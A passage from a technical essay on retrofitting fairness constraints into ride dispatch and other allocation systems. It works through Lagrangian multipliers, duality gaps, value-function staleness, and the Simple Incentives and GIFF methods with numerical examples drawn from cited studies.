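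The gain in stock sold is more believable, but it depends on a recommender that ignores stock when it makes its lists. A ride dispatcher's solver already prevents two passengers from getting the same driver, so there would probably be less of this kind of waste for a fairness constraint to remove.

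## Sequential decisions: why fixed penalties can fail

In ride dispatch, each match affects later ones, and a requirement such as a minimum hourly wage covers many batches.

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and a policy picks an action. The next state depends, partly at random, on that state and action alone. Each step also yields several rewards. The operator wants to maximize the first, r₀, and the others, r₁ to r_m, are quantities that must reach set levels. If V_i(π) is the long-run average of r_i under a policy π, the problem is to

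maximize V₀(π) subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for every i from 1 to m.

For a dispatcher, the state is the position of every driver and open order, and an action is a set of matches. The main reward r₀ could be revenue and r₁ the pay of drivers in an outlying district.

An operator who uses penalty weights works with the Lagrangian instead, which adds each constraint to the objective with a weight λ_i:

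L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ_i λ_i · (V_i(π) − c_i)

With the weights fixed, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one combined reward, r₀ + Σ λ_i r_i, because the levels c_i are constants. Any standard learning method can solve it, but the solution may not satisfy the constraints, even with the best possible weights.

### The right weight and the wrong policy

A policy that satisfies the constraints has nothing subtracted from its score, so the maximum of L under any nonnegative weights is an upper bound on the constrained optimum (the best score such a policy can achieve). The duality gap is the distance between the lowest of these bounds and the constrained optimum.

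If the dispatcher must pick one plan and keep it, the three-plan example from the first section has a gap between the best achievable revenue and the upper bound. With a pay floor of 15, the best single plan is B, which earns 88. The upper bound on revenue at weight λ is the largest of 100 − 5λ for plan A, 88 + 3λ for B and 80 + 15λ for C. This bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 95, so the gap is 7.

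*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap disappears when the operator can use any policy, including randomized ones, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every required level. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each pair of state and action, with later time discounted. Total rewards are linear in these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, there is a policy that produces it. The problem is therefore a linear program in the shares, which has no gap under these assumptions.

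In the example, the mixture uses A three quarters of the time and C one quarter. Pay averages 15, which just meets the floor, and revenue averages 95, which is 7 more than with B. The price of fairness falls from 12% to 5%.

Maximizing the weighted score may not find this mixture. At λ = 1, always running A, always running C, and any mixture of the two all give a Lagrangian of 95, so the score doesn't favor the mixture that meets the floor. The optimizer may well return A, which leaves pay at 10. Changing λ slightly only makes it choose A every time or C every time.

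Paternain and colleagues point out that their theorem does not supply a procedure, since maximizing over all possible policies is usually intractable. They show that when a neural network approximates the policies, the gap returns but is at most proportional to the approximation error. The result also depends on knowing how the system responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the policy must perform well under the worst of several possible responses. An operator unsure how drivers will react to a new rule could be in that position.

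### Three states and no weights that work

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a small system where an agent moves among three places. The agent is rewarded for being in R0, but it must spend at least a third of its time monitoring R1 and at least a third monitoring R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From either of those, it can stay or go back to R0.

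The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two allowed moves with equal probability at every step. It then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

If weights replace the two requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

| Weights | Behaviour with the highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 at every opportunity | Half the time in R0, so R1 and R2 cannot both get a third |
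| At least one above 1 | Stay for good in the region with the higher weight | The other region gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy has the same score |

The coin-tossing policy maximizes the score only in the last row, where every other policy does too. The operator therefore can't use those weights to choose a policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common. With fixed weights, at least one best policy always involves no randomness. Constrained problems often need randomness, and in those cases the best weights must leave several policies tied. If only one policy maximizes the score at the best weights, that policy also solves the constrained problem, and fixed weights work.

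### A multiplier that keeps moving

Their remedy is to replace the fixed weights with multipliers, which change while the system runs. Time is divided into periods. After period k, the operator compares the average of each constrained reward, r̄_i, with its required level and sets

λ_i,k+1 = max(0, λ_i,k − η · (r̄_i − c_i))

The step size η sets how far a shortfall or surplus moves the multiplier. In the next period, the system runs a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for the new multipliers.

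In the three-plan example, with a step size of 0.02, the multiplier rises by 0.1 after each period of A, when pay is 5 below the floor, and falls by 0.3 after each period of C, when pay is 15 above it.

| Period | Multiplier | Plan with the highest score | Revenue | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | A | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | A | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | A | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.05 | C | 80 | 30 |
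| 5 | 0.75 | A | 100 | 10 |

The cycle then repeats, and the dispatcher runs A three times for every C, the mixture that no fixed weight could produce. The multiplier never settles, and freezing it at any point would leave the system running A or C permanently.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that a system run in this way meets every constraint in the long run with probability one. Its main reward also averages at least

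P* − η·B²/2

where P* is the best constrained result and B is the largest possible difference between a constrained reward and its required level. In the example B is 15, so the theorem guarantees revenue of at least 95 − 2.25 = 92.75. The cycle in the table does better and reaches 95.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy exceeds every required level by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of what the current policy would produce in the long run. This last assumption is doubtful for dispatch, because drivers start each period wherever the previous policy left them. A second version replaces it with long enough periods and a further technical condition. Both versions assume that the system has a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for whatever value the multiplier takes, which is demanding for a retrofit.

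A smaller step size tightens the revenue guarantee, but it can leave drivers below the floor for longer at the start. If the multiplier begins at zero and never has to be held at its lower limit of zero, it equals the step size η times the total shortfall so far. With a step size of 0.02, the multiplier reaches 1 after the system has run A for ten periods and built up a total shortfall of 50. With a step size of 0.002, it takes 100 periods and a shortfall of 500. If a period is a day, drivers spend more than three months below the floor before the system first runs C.

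The system never makes up this shortfall, because the multiplier has to stay near 1 for C to be chosen. The long-run average still reaches 15, since a fixed shortfall spread over more and more days shrinks towards zero. An operator can avoid most of the shortfall by starting the multiplier near its likely final range, perhaps estimated with a simulator.

### What a long-run average hides

Even after the start-up phase, pay in the example is below the floor in three periods out of four. If a period lasts a few minutes, a driver's hourly pay is close to the average and nobody is much affected. If a period is a day, a driver who works only on A days always earns 10, while the operator can truthfully report average pay of 15. Plan B, which pays 18 every day, might be better for that driver despite having a lower average than C.

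*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) recommends average constraints for managing resources where momentary spikes are acceptable, such as an electricity grid. Spikes are less acceptable in rent and fuel bills.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) compares an average constraint with several stricter ones. A worst-case constraint allows no violations, a chance constraint limits how often they happen, and another limits the expected excess over a cost ceiling. In the three-plan example, stricter constraints lower revenue. A floor of 15 on average pay allows revenue of 95. If pay may fall below 15 in at most a quarter of periods, the dispatcher does best by running A for that quarter and B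 otherwise, for revenue of 91. If pay may never fall below 15, it has to run B, and revenue is 88.

To enforce the stricter kinds of constraint, Jiang and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state and deduct a penalty from the reward when that cost passes its limit. An infinite penalty gives the worst-case constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running total to the state but keeps the penalty bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on lost reward and violations. Both methods learn a new policy that takes the running total as an input, so an operator can't simply adopt them while leaving the learned models unchanged. The operator could still use a shorter accounting period with an ordinary multiplier.

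### Training for every multiplier

Adjusting multipliers while the system runs changes only a few numbers, but it has no effect on a policy trained to maximize revenue, because that policy doesn't take the multipliers as input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, they draw multipliers from the whole range that might occur, and the policy learns the best action for each combination of state and multipliers. Changing the multipliers in live use then switches the policy between behaviours it has already learned.

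In a test of this method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. After a million training iterations, the policy met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The test had no main reward, so it shows that the method can meet constraints but gives little evidence of how much reward would be lost by meeting them.

An operator could instead let an existing policy keep learning as the multiplier changes. On the three-state problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that such a policy reacted late. The multiplier for R1 passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile, the multiplier kept rising and the shortfall grew. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also describes weak constraint satisfaction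 and unstable oscillation as frequent problems with Lagrangian and penalty methods.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the oscillation by adding a quadratic penalty. It proves that the multipliers converge and that the method recovers the optimal policy. The method works during training, when a second network learns a separate multiplier for each state.

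A simulation by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues gives some idea of how hard it is to choose fixed weights instead. Buildings with solar panels and batteries had to keep average grid use below 27% of peak demand without postponing their own needs forever. The researchers trained 414 sets of policies, each with a different fixed pair of weights, and only seven met both requirements. That proportion depends on which weights they tried, so it is not a general failure rate. A policy trained across a range of multipliers met both requirements when the buildings adjusted the multipliers during operation and averaged one of them with their neighbours.

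When the buildings did not share multipliers, the system still met the grid limit, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. The multipliers of two high-demand buildings rose to 15, the top of the training range, and stayed there. A multiplier at the top of its range is a useful warning, because the policy has learned no stronger response. The method scaled to 1,000 buildings, but it assumes that one building's actions do not change another's state, which would rarely be true of drivers competing for the same orders.

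### Systems that solve a new problem in every batch

A dispatcher with an explicit matching step is in a better position. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the dispatcher at Lyft, the US ride-hailing company. Much like DiDi's, it solves a new weighted matching problem every few seconds. According to the paper, most improvements to the algorithm over the years amounted to choosing better weights or better filters for which driver-rider pairs to consider.

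The operator can replace a pair's usual weight w with w + λ·d, where d is the amount the match would pay a driver in the outlying district. When λ changes, the solver finds the best matching for the new value within seconds. For the batch itself, the system can therefore already find the best action for every multiplier, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues needed training to achieve.

For some systems, that is enough to give strong guarantees. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) studies how an operator can allocate limited resources to requests as they arrive, without knowing what will come next. In its advertising example, a website has promised space to several advertisers and must assign each ad slot as a user appears. The operator wants clicks but also wants every advertiser to receive a reasonable share of its maximum allocation.

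The operator adds a fairness term to total expected clicks, such as a fixed weight times the lowest share any advertiser receives. The algorithm keeps a separate price μ_j for each advertiser j. When a slot arrives, it goes to the advertiser with the highest value of q_j − μ_j, where q_j is the estimated chance of a click, or to nobody if every value is negative. In simplified form, the algorithm then updates each price:

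μ_j ← μ_j + η · (x_j − ρ_j)

Here x_j is 1 if advertiser j received the slot and 0 otherwise, and ρ_j is the advertiser's maximum allocation per request. Advertiser j's price rises when the advertiser gets more than ρ_j and falls when it gets less.

Prices normally stop at zero, but a fairness term can make them negative, which acts as a subsidy. An advertiser with a 3% chance of a click and a price of −0.02 would beat one with a 4.5% chance and a price of zero. The fairness weight limits the total subsidy. The weight and the click model stay fixed while the prices that carry out the policy change.

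Balseiro and colleagues measure regret, or how far the algorithm falls short of the best allocation possible if every request were known in advance. If requests are independent draws from one unknown distribution, regret over T requests grows no faster than the square root of T, and no algorithm can improve on this rate under their assumptions. At that rate, a regret of 100 after 10,000 requests would grow to about 1,000 after a million, so the loss per request would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

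The guarantee is much weaker when requests can follow any pattern. For matching with this fairness term, the algorithm achieves at least 1/(1 + 1/ρ) of the best possible result in the long run, where ρ is the smallest of the advertisers' maximum allocations. With ten advertisers each allowed at most a tenth of the slots, that is one eleventh. The guarantee without the fairness term is only one tenth, so most of the weakness comes from not knowing future requests.

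They also ran a simulation with 12 advertisers, using click rates from a model fitted to real advertising data. One setting of the fairness weight doubled the lowest share while reducing expected clicks by about 4%. The simulated requests were independent draws, as the stronger guarantee requires. Real demand changes with the hour and the weather, and they left those changes to future work.

In this model, assigning a slot uses up part of an advertiser's allocation but doesn't affect which user arrives next. This is a reasonable approximation for many advertising systems. But in ride dispatch, each match changes where drivers will be for later requests, so the guarantee does not carry over.

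### Value functions that describe the old rules

Dispatchers use a value function to account for those later requests. Its estimates reflect the rules in force when the system collected its data, so a new constraint can make them wrong even though the model hasn't changed. This is the main technical objection to retrofitting dispatchers.

Suppose zone X is an airport with a value of 10, meaning that a driver who arrives there can expect to earn 10 over the rest of the day. Zone Y has a value of 6. The city then caps airport pickups, and X's true value falls to 4. If two otherwise equal trips end in X and Y, a dispatcher still using the old values favours the trip to X by 4, although the driver could expect to earn 2 more after the trip to Y.

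A multiplier on airport pickups would not correct this. It makes the solver assign fewer orders that start at the airport, so the company complies with the cap. But the credit for trips that end there stays at 10, so drivers keep arriving and lose income while they wait for orders they are no longer allowed to take.

The retrofit also lacks an estimate of how today's matches affect the constraint later. For a multiplier λ, the correct score of an action is Q₀ + λ·Q₁, where Q₀ is the future main reward and Q₁ is the future contribution to the constrained quantity, both under the new policy. A typical retrofit has only an old estimate of Q₀ and the immediate contribution to the constraint. If a trip would leave a driver in a neglected district, where they could pick up the next passenger, the trip's score includes no fairness credit for that. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged this shortsightedness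 in their own method.

With these errors, the system no longer maximizes the Lagrangian, so near-optimal revenue is no longer guaranteed. But under any policy, the update rule still limits the total shortfall on the constraint after k periods to at most (λ_k − λ_0)/η. If the multiplier stays below some ceiling, the average shortfall must therefore shrink to zero, however inaccurate the value function is.

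The multiplier will never stop rising if even a very high multiplier can't make the system meet the floor. This could happen, for instance, because the old value function keeps drawing drivers so far from the district that none are available to serve it. An operator would notice the multiplier's continued rise long before the averages became conclusive.

Whether the value function recovers depends on how it learns. According to Azagirre and colleagues, earlier ride-matching systems typically trained a model on stored data, ran it for an extended period, and then repeated the process. In such a system, the airport's value stays at 10 until the next training run. Lyft's system instead updates its estimates in real time from the results of its current policy.

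If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and what drivers now earn, the airport's estimated value falls below 6 after 11 updates. An estimate that is too high tends to fall fairly quickly, because the system keeps sending drivers to that place and collecting new data on their earnings. But if a new rule makes a quiet district more valuable than its estimate, the correction may take much longer, because few drivers will go there.

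Learning can correct a value function only for effects that the reward measures. A value function that learns from fares will eventually reflect that the airport pays less, but not that a driver in a neglected district helps the company meet a service requirement. Adding that benefit to the reward would be retraining in the sense used here.

The multiplier also has to change slowly enough for the value function to keep up. Paternain and colleagues note that algorithms which update a policy and its multipliers together change the policy faster than the multipliers, so the multipliers are almost constant while the policy adjusts. A value table that updates every few seconds could probably follow a multiplier that changes once a day, if enough drivers pass through each zone.

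A slow-learning value table may still be wrong when the dispatcher alternates between two plans. Suppose the airport is worth 10 under plan A and 4 under plan C, and the dispatcher runs A for three periods out of every four. The table would settle near the average, 8.5. If zone Y is worth 6 under both plans, the dispatcher would correctly choose the airport under A but wrongly choose it under C. A value function that took the multiplier as an input could represent both cases, but the operator would have to train it.

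## Simulated ride dispatch with fairness added at the matching step

A value function trained before a fairness term was added may still work well enough with it. Short of a live test, the most direct way to check is to add the term at the matching step of a dispatcher that uses a trained value function, then run the dispatcher on recorded taxi trips. Researchers have done this with Simple Incentives, the method of Kumar and colleagues, and with GIFF, a later generalization.

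### A bonus derived from variance

Simple Incentives works on dispatchers for pooled rides, in which one vehicle can carry several passengers with different destinations. Every minute, the dispatcher lists the sets of requests that each vehicle could take on. It gives vehicle i and set a the score

s(i, a) = R(i, a) + V(i, a)

where R is the immediate reward and V is the learned estimate of what follows. A solver then finds the combination with the highest total score.

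Kumar and colleagues derive their bonus from the variance of some outcome z, such as income, whose mean across n drivers is z̄. If a match raises z_i by a small amount Δ and barely moves the mean, the variance falls by about

(2/n) · (z̄ − z_i) · Δ

Matching someone below the mean therefore reduces variance, and the further below they are, the larger the reduction. Simple Incentives multiplies this reduction by a penalty weight, which includes the constant 2/n, and adds the result to the score.

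For drivers, z_i is the driver's income so far divided by the highest income in the fleet, and Δ is proportional to the reward. The new score is

s(i, a) + w_d · (z̄ − z_i) · R(i, a)

For passengers, each group consists of everyone travelling between a given pair of neighbourhoods, and z is the share of the group's requests that the fleet has served. One ride changes that share very little, so the method treats Δ as a constant:

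s(i, a) + w_p · Σ_r (z̄ − z_r)

The sum covers the requests r in the set.

Suppose two drivers compete for a trip with a fare of 8. The first has a score of 10 and the second a score of 9, perhaps because the second is further away. Their scaled incomes are 0.9 and 0.3, and the fleet's mean is 0.6. The scores become 10 − 2.4·w_d and 9 + 2.4·w_d, so the poorer driver gets the trip once w_d exceeds about 0.21.

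The dispatcher gives up 1 unit of score by doing this. The richer driver loses a fare of 8, unless another trip turns up, and the passenger may wait a little longer. The weight sets how much score the dispatcher will give up for this pair of drivers. At a weight of 1, the poorer driver would get the trip even with a score 4 units lower.

A positive-only variant, SI(+), leaves out the deductions for those above the mean. In the example, the richer driver's score stays at 10, and the poorer driver gets the trip only once the weight reaches about 0.42, when their bonus is large enough to win it.

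Kumar and colleagues prove that the method can help the worst-off, assuming each vehicle accepts at most one request per round. If the ordinary matching leaves out a request from the worst-served group, and a vehicle that could have taken it serves another group instead, some weight raises the group's service rate. With SI(+), some weight also gets a below-average driver their most rewarding trip, if no other below-average driver could take it. The proofs don't give the size of the weight or the number of rides lost elsewhere.

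### Against a method that needs retraining

The tests used 1,000 vehicles and 24 hours of yellow taxi requests in Manhattan. Passengers would wait at most five minutes for a pickup, and the dispatcher dropped requests it could not match within a minute. Every request had a value of 1, so the main objective was the number of passengers served, and a driver's "income" was the number of trips they made, regardless of length.

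Kumar and colleagues added fairness bonuses to four dispatchers, including NeurADP, whose value function is a neural network. They looked for the fairest result that kept at least 95% of the original service rate. Passenger fairness improved on all four, as measured by both the Gini index and the worst-off group's outcome. A loss of at most 5% in service rate is small compared with the worst-case bounds on the price of fairness for so many parties.

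Driver fairness improved on three of the four dispatchers. The exception was a decentralized dispatcher in which each vehicle picks its own trips. A driver's bonus scales all of that driver's options by the same factor, so the top-ranked option stays the same. This kind of retrofit needs a step that compares drivers with each other.

The main competing method, from Raman, Shah and Dickerson's *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021), trained a value function to maximize total income minus a weighted penalty on the variance of incomes or service rates. That method needs retraining for each new weight, while Simple Incentives used the same NeurADP network, trained without a fairness term, at every setting.

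For passengers, the retrained method beat the full version of Simple Incentives only where both served about 65% of requests. SI(+) achieved similar fairness while serving many more passengers. For drivers, the retrained method served far fewer passengers than NeurADP, and both versions of Simple Incentives did better.

One likely reason is that an extra trip hardly changes the variance of a long record, so a fixed penalty on variance loses its effect as the record grows. Simple Incentives uses the current gap between a driver and the mean, which doesn't shrink just because the record is long. However, Kumar and colleagues used the trained method's suggested settings on 1,000 vehicles, whereas Raman and colleagues had tested it on fleets of 10 to 200. Better tuning might have narrowed the difference, so the result is evidence only against this trained method, not fairness-aware training in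 general.

More surprisingly, when both bonuses were applied together, 15 of the 175 combinations of weights and variants beat plain NeurADP on the service rate and all four fairness measures. If NeurADP had already been choosing the best possible matches, the bonuses could have raised the service rate only by luck. The learned values probably left room for improvement, and small bonuses happened to use some of it. All 15 combinations had weights of 2 or less, which makes pure chance less likely, but an operator with a better dispatcher should expect fewer such gains.

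In their own tests, Raman and colleagues found that penalizing the variance of driver income narrowed the spread by lowering incomes across the board. None of their objectives raised the lowest earners' pay above what they got from a dispatcher that simply maximized the number of requests served. This levelling down happened in a system trained for fairness from the start, so retraining doesn't fix a badly chosen measure.

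The same objective sometimes helped passengers too. With 50 drivers, it served more requests than the standard objective, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Raman and colleagues think this was because drivers took shorter, cheaper trips. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips for all of them, and the standard objective served passengers better.

### Computing fairness from Q-values

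Simple Incentives is specific to ridesharing and to variance as the measure of fairness. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) presents GIFF, which is designed to work with many measures of fairness and any system that has Q-values. The operator chooses a function F that turns everyone's accumulated payoffs, Z, into a single number, where higher is fairer. GIFF then tries to increase a weighted combination of total payoff and F.

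It first computes a fairness gain for each option. If agent i takes action a, the gain is

ΔF(i, a) = F(Z with z_i raised by Q(i, a)) − F(Z)

GIFF uses the Q-value as a proxy for what the agent will receive, so it needs no other model of rewards. It evaluates one agent at a time because checking every joint assignment would take far too long.

With the negative of variance as F, the gain works out to

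(2/n) · Q · (z̄ − z_i) − ((n − 1)/n²) · Q²

The first part is the driver term from Simple Incentives, with Q in place of R. The second accounts for overshooting the mean. Suppose a driver has earned 59, the mean is 60 and the trip is worth 8. The driver would go from 1 below the old mean to 7 above it, which increases inequality. Simple Incentives gives this match a small bonus, while GIFF gives it a negative fairness gain.

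Monotonic measures cause a different problem. Under alpha-fairness, any extra payoff counts as an improvement, even for the richest driver. The fairness gain doesn't reflect the fact that a poorer driver could have had the trip instead. GIFF therefore subtracts the average gain that the same trip would bring to the other agents who could take it:

F_adv(i, a) = ΔF(i, a) − average of ΔF(j, a) over the other agents j

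It multiplies the result by ΔQ, the difference between the action's Q-value and that of the agent's worst option. The full modified score is

(1 − β) · Q + β · (ΔF + δ · F_adv · ΔQ)

Here β sets the importance of fairness, from 0 to 1, and δ sets the strength of the correction. Kumar and Yeoh found that values of δ below 0.5 usually worked well.

To illustrate the correction, suppose the two drivers from the earlier example have Q-values of 10 and 9 and have earned 90 and 30 so far. Fairness is the sum of the logarithms of their incomes, and each driver's worst option is to wait, which has a value of 0.

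| | Richer driver | Poorer driver |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 10 | 9 |
| Fairness gain | 0.105 | 0.262 |
| Gain relative to the other driver | −0.157 | 0.157 |
| Correction at δ = 0.3 | −0.47 | 0.42 |
| Modified score at β = 0.5 | 4.82 | 4.84 |

The poorer driver narrowly gets the trip at β = 0.5. Without the correction, β would have to exceed 0.86.

A given β has less effect as drivers' incomes accumulate. If the drivers had earned 9,000 and 3,000 over several months, a single trip would barely change the logarithm of either income, and β would have to be about 0.99 for the trip to go to the other driver. An operator could avoid this by using average payoffs or by counting only recent income.

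### Two guarantees and their assumption

GIFF calculates fairness gains separately and adds them up, although all the assignments happen at once. Kumar and Yeoh prove that the true improvement in fairness is at least as large as this sum when no assignment reduces anyone's payoff. The result holds whether fairness is measured by alpha-fairness, the generalized Gini function, the lowest payoff or negative variance, and for alpha-fairness the sum equals the true improvement.

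For variance, it can be very pessimistic. Suppose two drivers have each earned 10 and each is about to get a trip worth 5. Either trip alone would raise the variance from 0 to 6.25, so S is −12.5. With both trips, the drivers' earnings stay equal and the variance stays at 0.

Kumar and Yeoh suggest that an operator could turn the bound into a hard constraint, requiring S to reach a set level in every round. In this example, requiring S to be at least 0 would leave both drivers idle. Alpha-fairness would be safer to constrain, since idling a driver can't increase it.

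The second theorem is that raising β never lowers the value of S for the chosen assignment. An assignment with a smaller S than the one chosen at a low β can only become less competitive as fairness gets more weight, so it can't overtake the original choice.

The theorem covers a single round with the correction turned off. With the correction on, the same argument applies to the total of gains and corrections, but S alone could fall. The theorem also doesn't apply to comparisons of whole days, because the vehicles end up in different places after the first round.

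Both results assume that each Q-value equals the agent's payoff from that round's assignment. In dispatch, a Q-value usually covers later trips too. A driver with a fare of 8 and a Q-value of 40 would be credited with 40 as soon as the trip was assigned. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge the simplification and argue that accurate long-term values would still lead to the right improvement, only later. A value function that describes the old rules, the problem discussed in the previous section, would not give accurate values.

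### Rides, shelter places and a shared job

Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF on three tasks. The first was again ride dispatch in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles, this time from 8 a.m. to noon. GIFF and Simple Incentives used the same trained Q-values, and both were meant to reduce variance.

For both passengers and drivers, GIFF gave a better trade-off than the full version of Simple Incentives (SI). For passengers, SI(+) did slightly better than basic GIFF, but a positive-only version of GIFF matched it. For drivers, SI(+) at high weights left trip counts less equal than no intervention did, while GIFF kept reducing the variance in trip counts as its weight increased.

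The failure contrasts with the 2023 tests, in which SI(+) had done better for drivers as well. Those tests covered a full day and measured the Gini index and the lowest income instead of variance. SI(+) may have failed partly because it treats a driver slightly above the mean exactly like one far above it, so it does nothing to hold back the highest earners. An operator can't assume that a larger bonus for poorer drivers will always make drivers' incomes more equal.

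The second task assigned 13,940 households to four kinds of homelessness assistance: prevention, emergency shelter, transitional housing and rapid rehousing. An existing statistical model had estimated each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each option. The number of places was fixed, with only 846 for rapid rehousing, and the system assigned households in 30-day batches. The goal was to reduce both the total risk and the Gini index of average risk across groups.

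Kumar and Yeoh ran the test 38 times, grouping households by a different feature each time, such as race, gender or family size. They allowed total risk to rise by various amounts. In 90% of the groupings, GIFF could reduce the Gini index by 60%. An adapted version of Simple Incentives was less reliable. In the worst tenth of the cases where it came second, its reduction was more than 40 percentage points smaller than the largest.

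Each run protected only one set of groups, so equal risk by family size may have hidden large differences by race. The outcomes were also predictions, so the test shows that GIFF can reassign places to equalize predicted risk, but any error in those predictions would carry over to real households.

In the third task, four agents shared one job for 100 steps. The agent holding it earned a reward of 1 per step and had to give up one step's reward to let another agent take over. If one agent kept the job throughout, it would earn 100 and the others nothing. If the agents switched constantly, they would split a total of 50. The ideal plan gives each agent one turn of 24 steps, for a total of 96.

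Keeping the job always had a positive fairness gain under the measures used, and giving it up had a gain of zero, so without the correction the first holder would have kept the job for all 100 steps even at β = 1. With alpha-fairness and a δ of about 0.1, GIFF came close to the ideal total. With the generalized Gini function, the correction began to have an effect at a δ of around 0.3, and high values of both β and δ led to constant turn-taking.

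GIFF had no information about how long the task would last, but Kumar and Yeoh found good settings for it by running the whole task many times on a grid of values for β and δ. A platform could do the same in a simulator if the simulator were accurate enough, but it couldn't repeat the same day in a real city until the settings worked.

### Income over time and income after the fact

The dispatcher also needs a definition of equal income. In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) proposed spreading fairness over time, so that a driver can make up for a bad day later in the week or month. They compared parity, which requires every driver to accumulate the same income, with proportional fairness, which requires the same income per active hour.

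If one driver works 20 hours a week and another works 40, equal total earnings would mean the first is paid twice as much per hour. This problem did not arise in the Manhattan tests of Simple Incentives because every simulated driver worked all 24 hours, but a live system would have to address it.

Sühr and colleagues also had data from a real market, covering a month of work by 1,462 drivers on a taxi app in a large Asian city. The app sent each passenger the nearest available taxi. Half of the drivers shared 28% of the total income, while the top fifth earned 40%. The lowest-earning tenth made almost nothing. After about the first week, inequality grew as the month went on, which suggests that chance alone wasn't going to make incomes more equal.

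Only about 20% of the available driver capacity was in use, which left plenty of room to give trips to other drivers. In the experiments, equalizing income increased passengers' waiting times by what the researchers considered a reasonable amount. Sending a distant driver makes the passenger wait longer and the driver cover more unpaid distance. Some simple changes meant to improve fairness reduced both total income and equality.

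A platform could instead leave the matching alone and redistribute the money afterwards. Raman and colleagues tested a scheme in which drivers keep a fraction r of their earnings and pay the rest into a pool. The pool goes to drivers whose remaining pay is below their Shapley value. A driver's Shapley value is the amount they add to the fleet's total income, averaged over all the orders in which the drivers could have joined.

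Suppose two drivers are near a single trip worth $10. Whichever one joins first adds $10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of $5. The dispatcher sends one driver. If r is 0.8, that driver keeps $8 and the other gets $2. If r is 0.5, both get $5.

In the simulation, values of r between 0.5 and 0.9 brought most drivers' pay close to their Shapley values. Drivers still had a reason to be useful, since doubling a driver's value at r = 0.9 raised that driver's pay by about 80% on average. Passengers lost nothing because no match changed. The entire cost fell on drivers who had earned more than their Shapley value, and these drivers could not leave in the simulation.

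The scheme needs no access to the dispatcher's learned models, but it requires control over pay and estimates of what the fleet would have earned without each driver. Raman and colleagues approximated those earnings by random sampling. A driver might find it hard to check a deduction calculated that way.

### When another module already does the work

Live platforms also influence where idle drivers go. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *RideSkill*, tested a fairness adjustment alongside a repositioning module that sends idle vehicles towards expected demand. The adjustment gives each driver a budget,

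exp(−ρ · z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the driver's income exceeds the mean, and ρ sets the strength. At ρ = 0.5, a driver one standard deviation below the mean has a budget of 1.65, and a driver one above it has a budget of 0.61. The dispatcher multiplies each driver's match scores by the budget.

Before applying the budget, RideSkill rescales a driver's scores to average zero, which leaves many of them negative. A budget above 1 therefore raises the driver's scores for their best orders and lowers the rest, whereas a bonus would raise them all.

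Without repositioning, stronger budgets made work more equal across vehicles with little effect on overall performance. They helped much less with repositioning on, because it already made work more equal by moving idle vehicles, which tended to have earned less, to busier areas. Repositioning had this effect even with the budgets off, although Zhao and colleagues had trained the repositioning module with the budgets as one of its inputs.

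A fairness term that performs well with the dispatcher alone may therefore add little to a complete system, so an operator should test it with the other modules running. Repositioning can improve fairness only if drivers go where the platform sends them, and Zhao and colleagues note that some platforms don't have that much control.

### If fairer treatment brings people back

All these simulations take the supply of drivers as given. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, modelled a case in which supply depends on how suppliers were treated in the past. They studied a virtual power plant, a company that pays households to supply battery power or use less electricity when the grid needs it. To maximize profit today, the company repeatedly calls on the cheapest households.

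In the model, each household has a participation level, S, which is a weighted average of how much the company has used it in the past. A higher level makes more energy available next time, but with diminishing returns. In the simulation, availability is

1 − exp(−6S)

If two households have levels of 0.1 and 0.5, their availability adds up to 1.40, compared with 1.67 if both have a level of 0.3. The average level is the same, but sharing the work equally gives the company 19% more availability. Chen and Xu prove that fairer allocation always raises expected availability in the next period if total use stays the same and the response is increasing and strictly concave, as it is here.

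How drivers' chances of returning change with their earnings matters a great deal. Suppose four drivers will come back tomorrow only if they earn at least $100 today, and there is $200 of work. If two drivers split it equally, both return, but if all four do, each earns $50 and none return. The theorem does not cover thresholds like this, which seem plausible for people who have to pay rent or a car lease.

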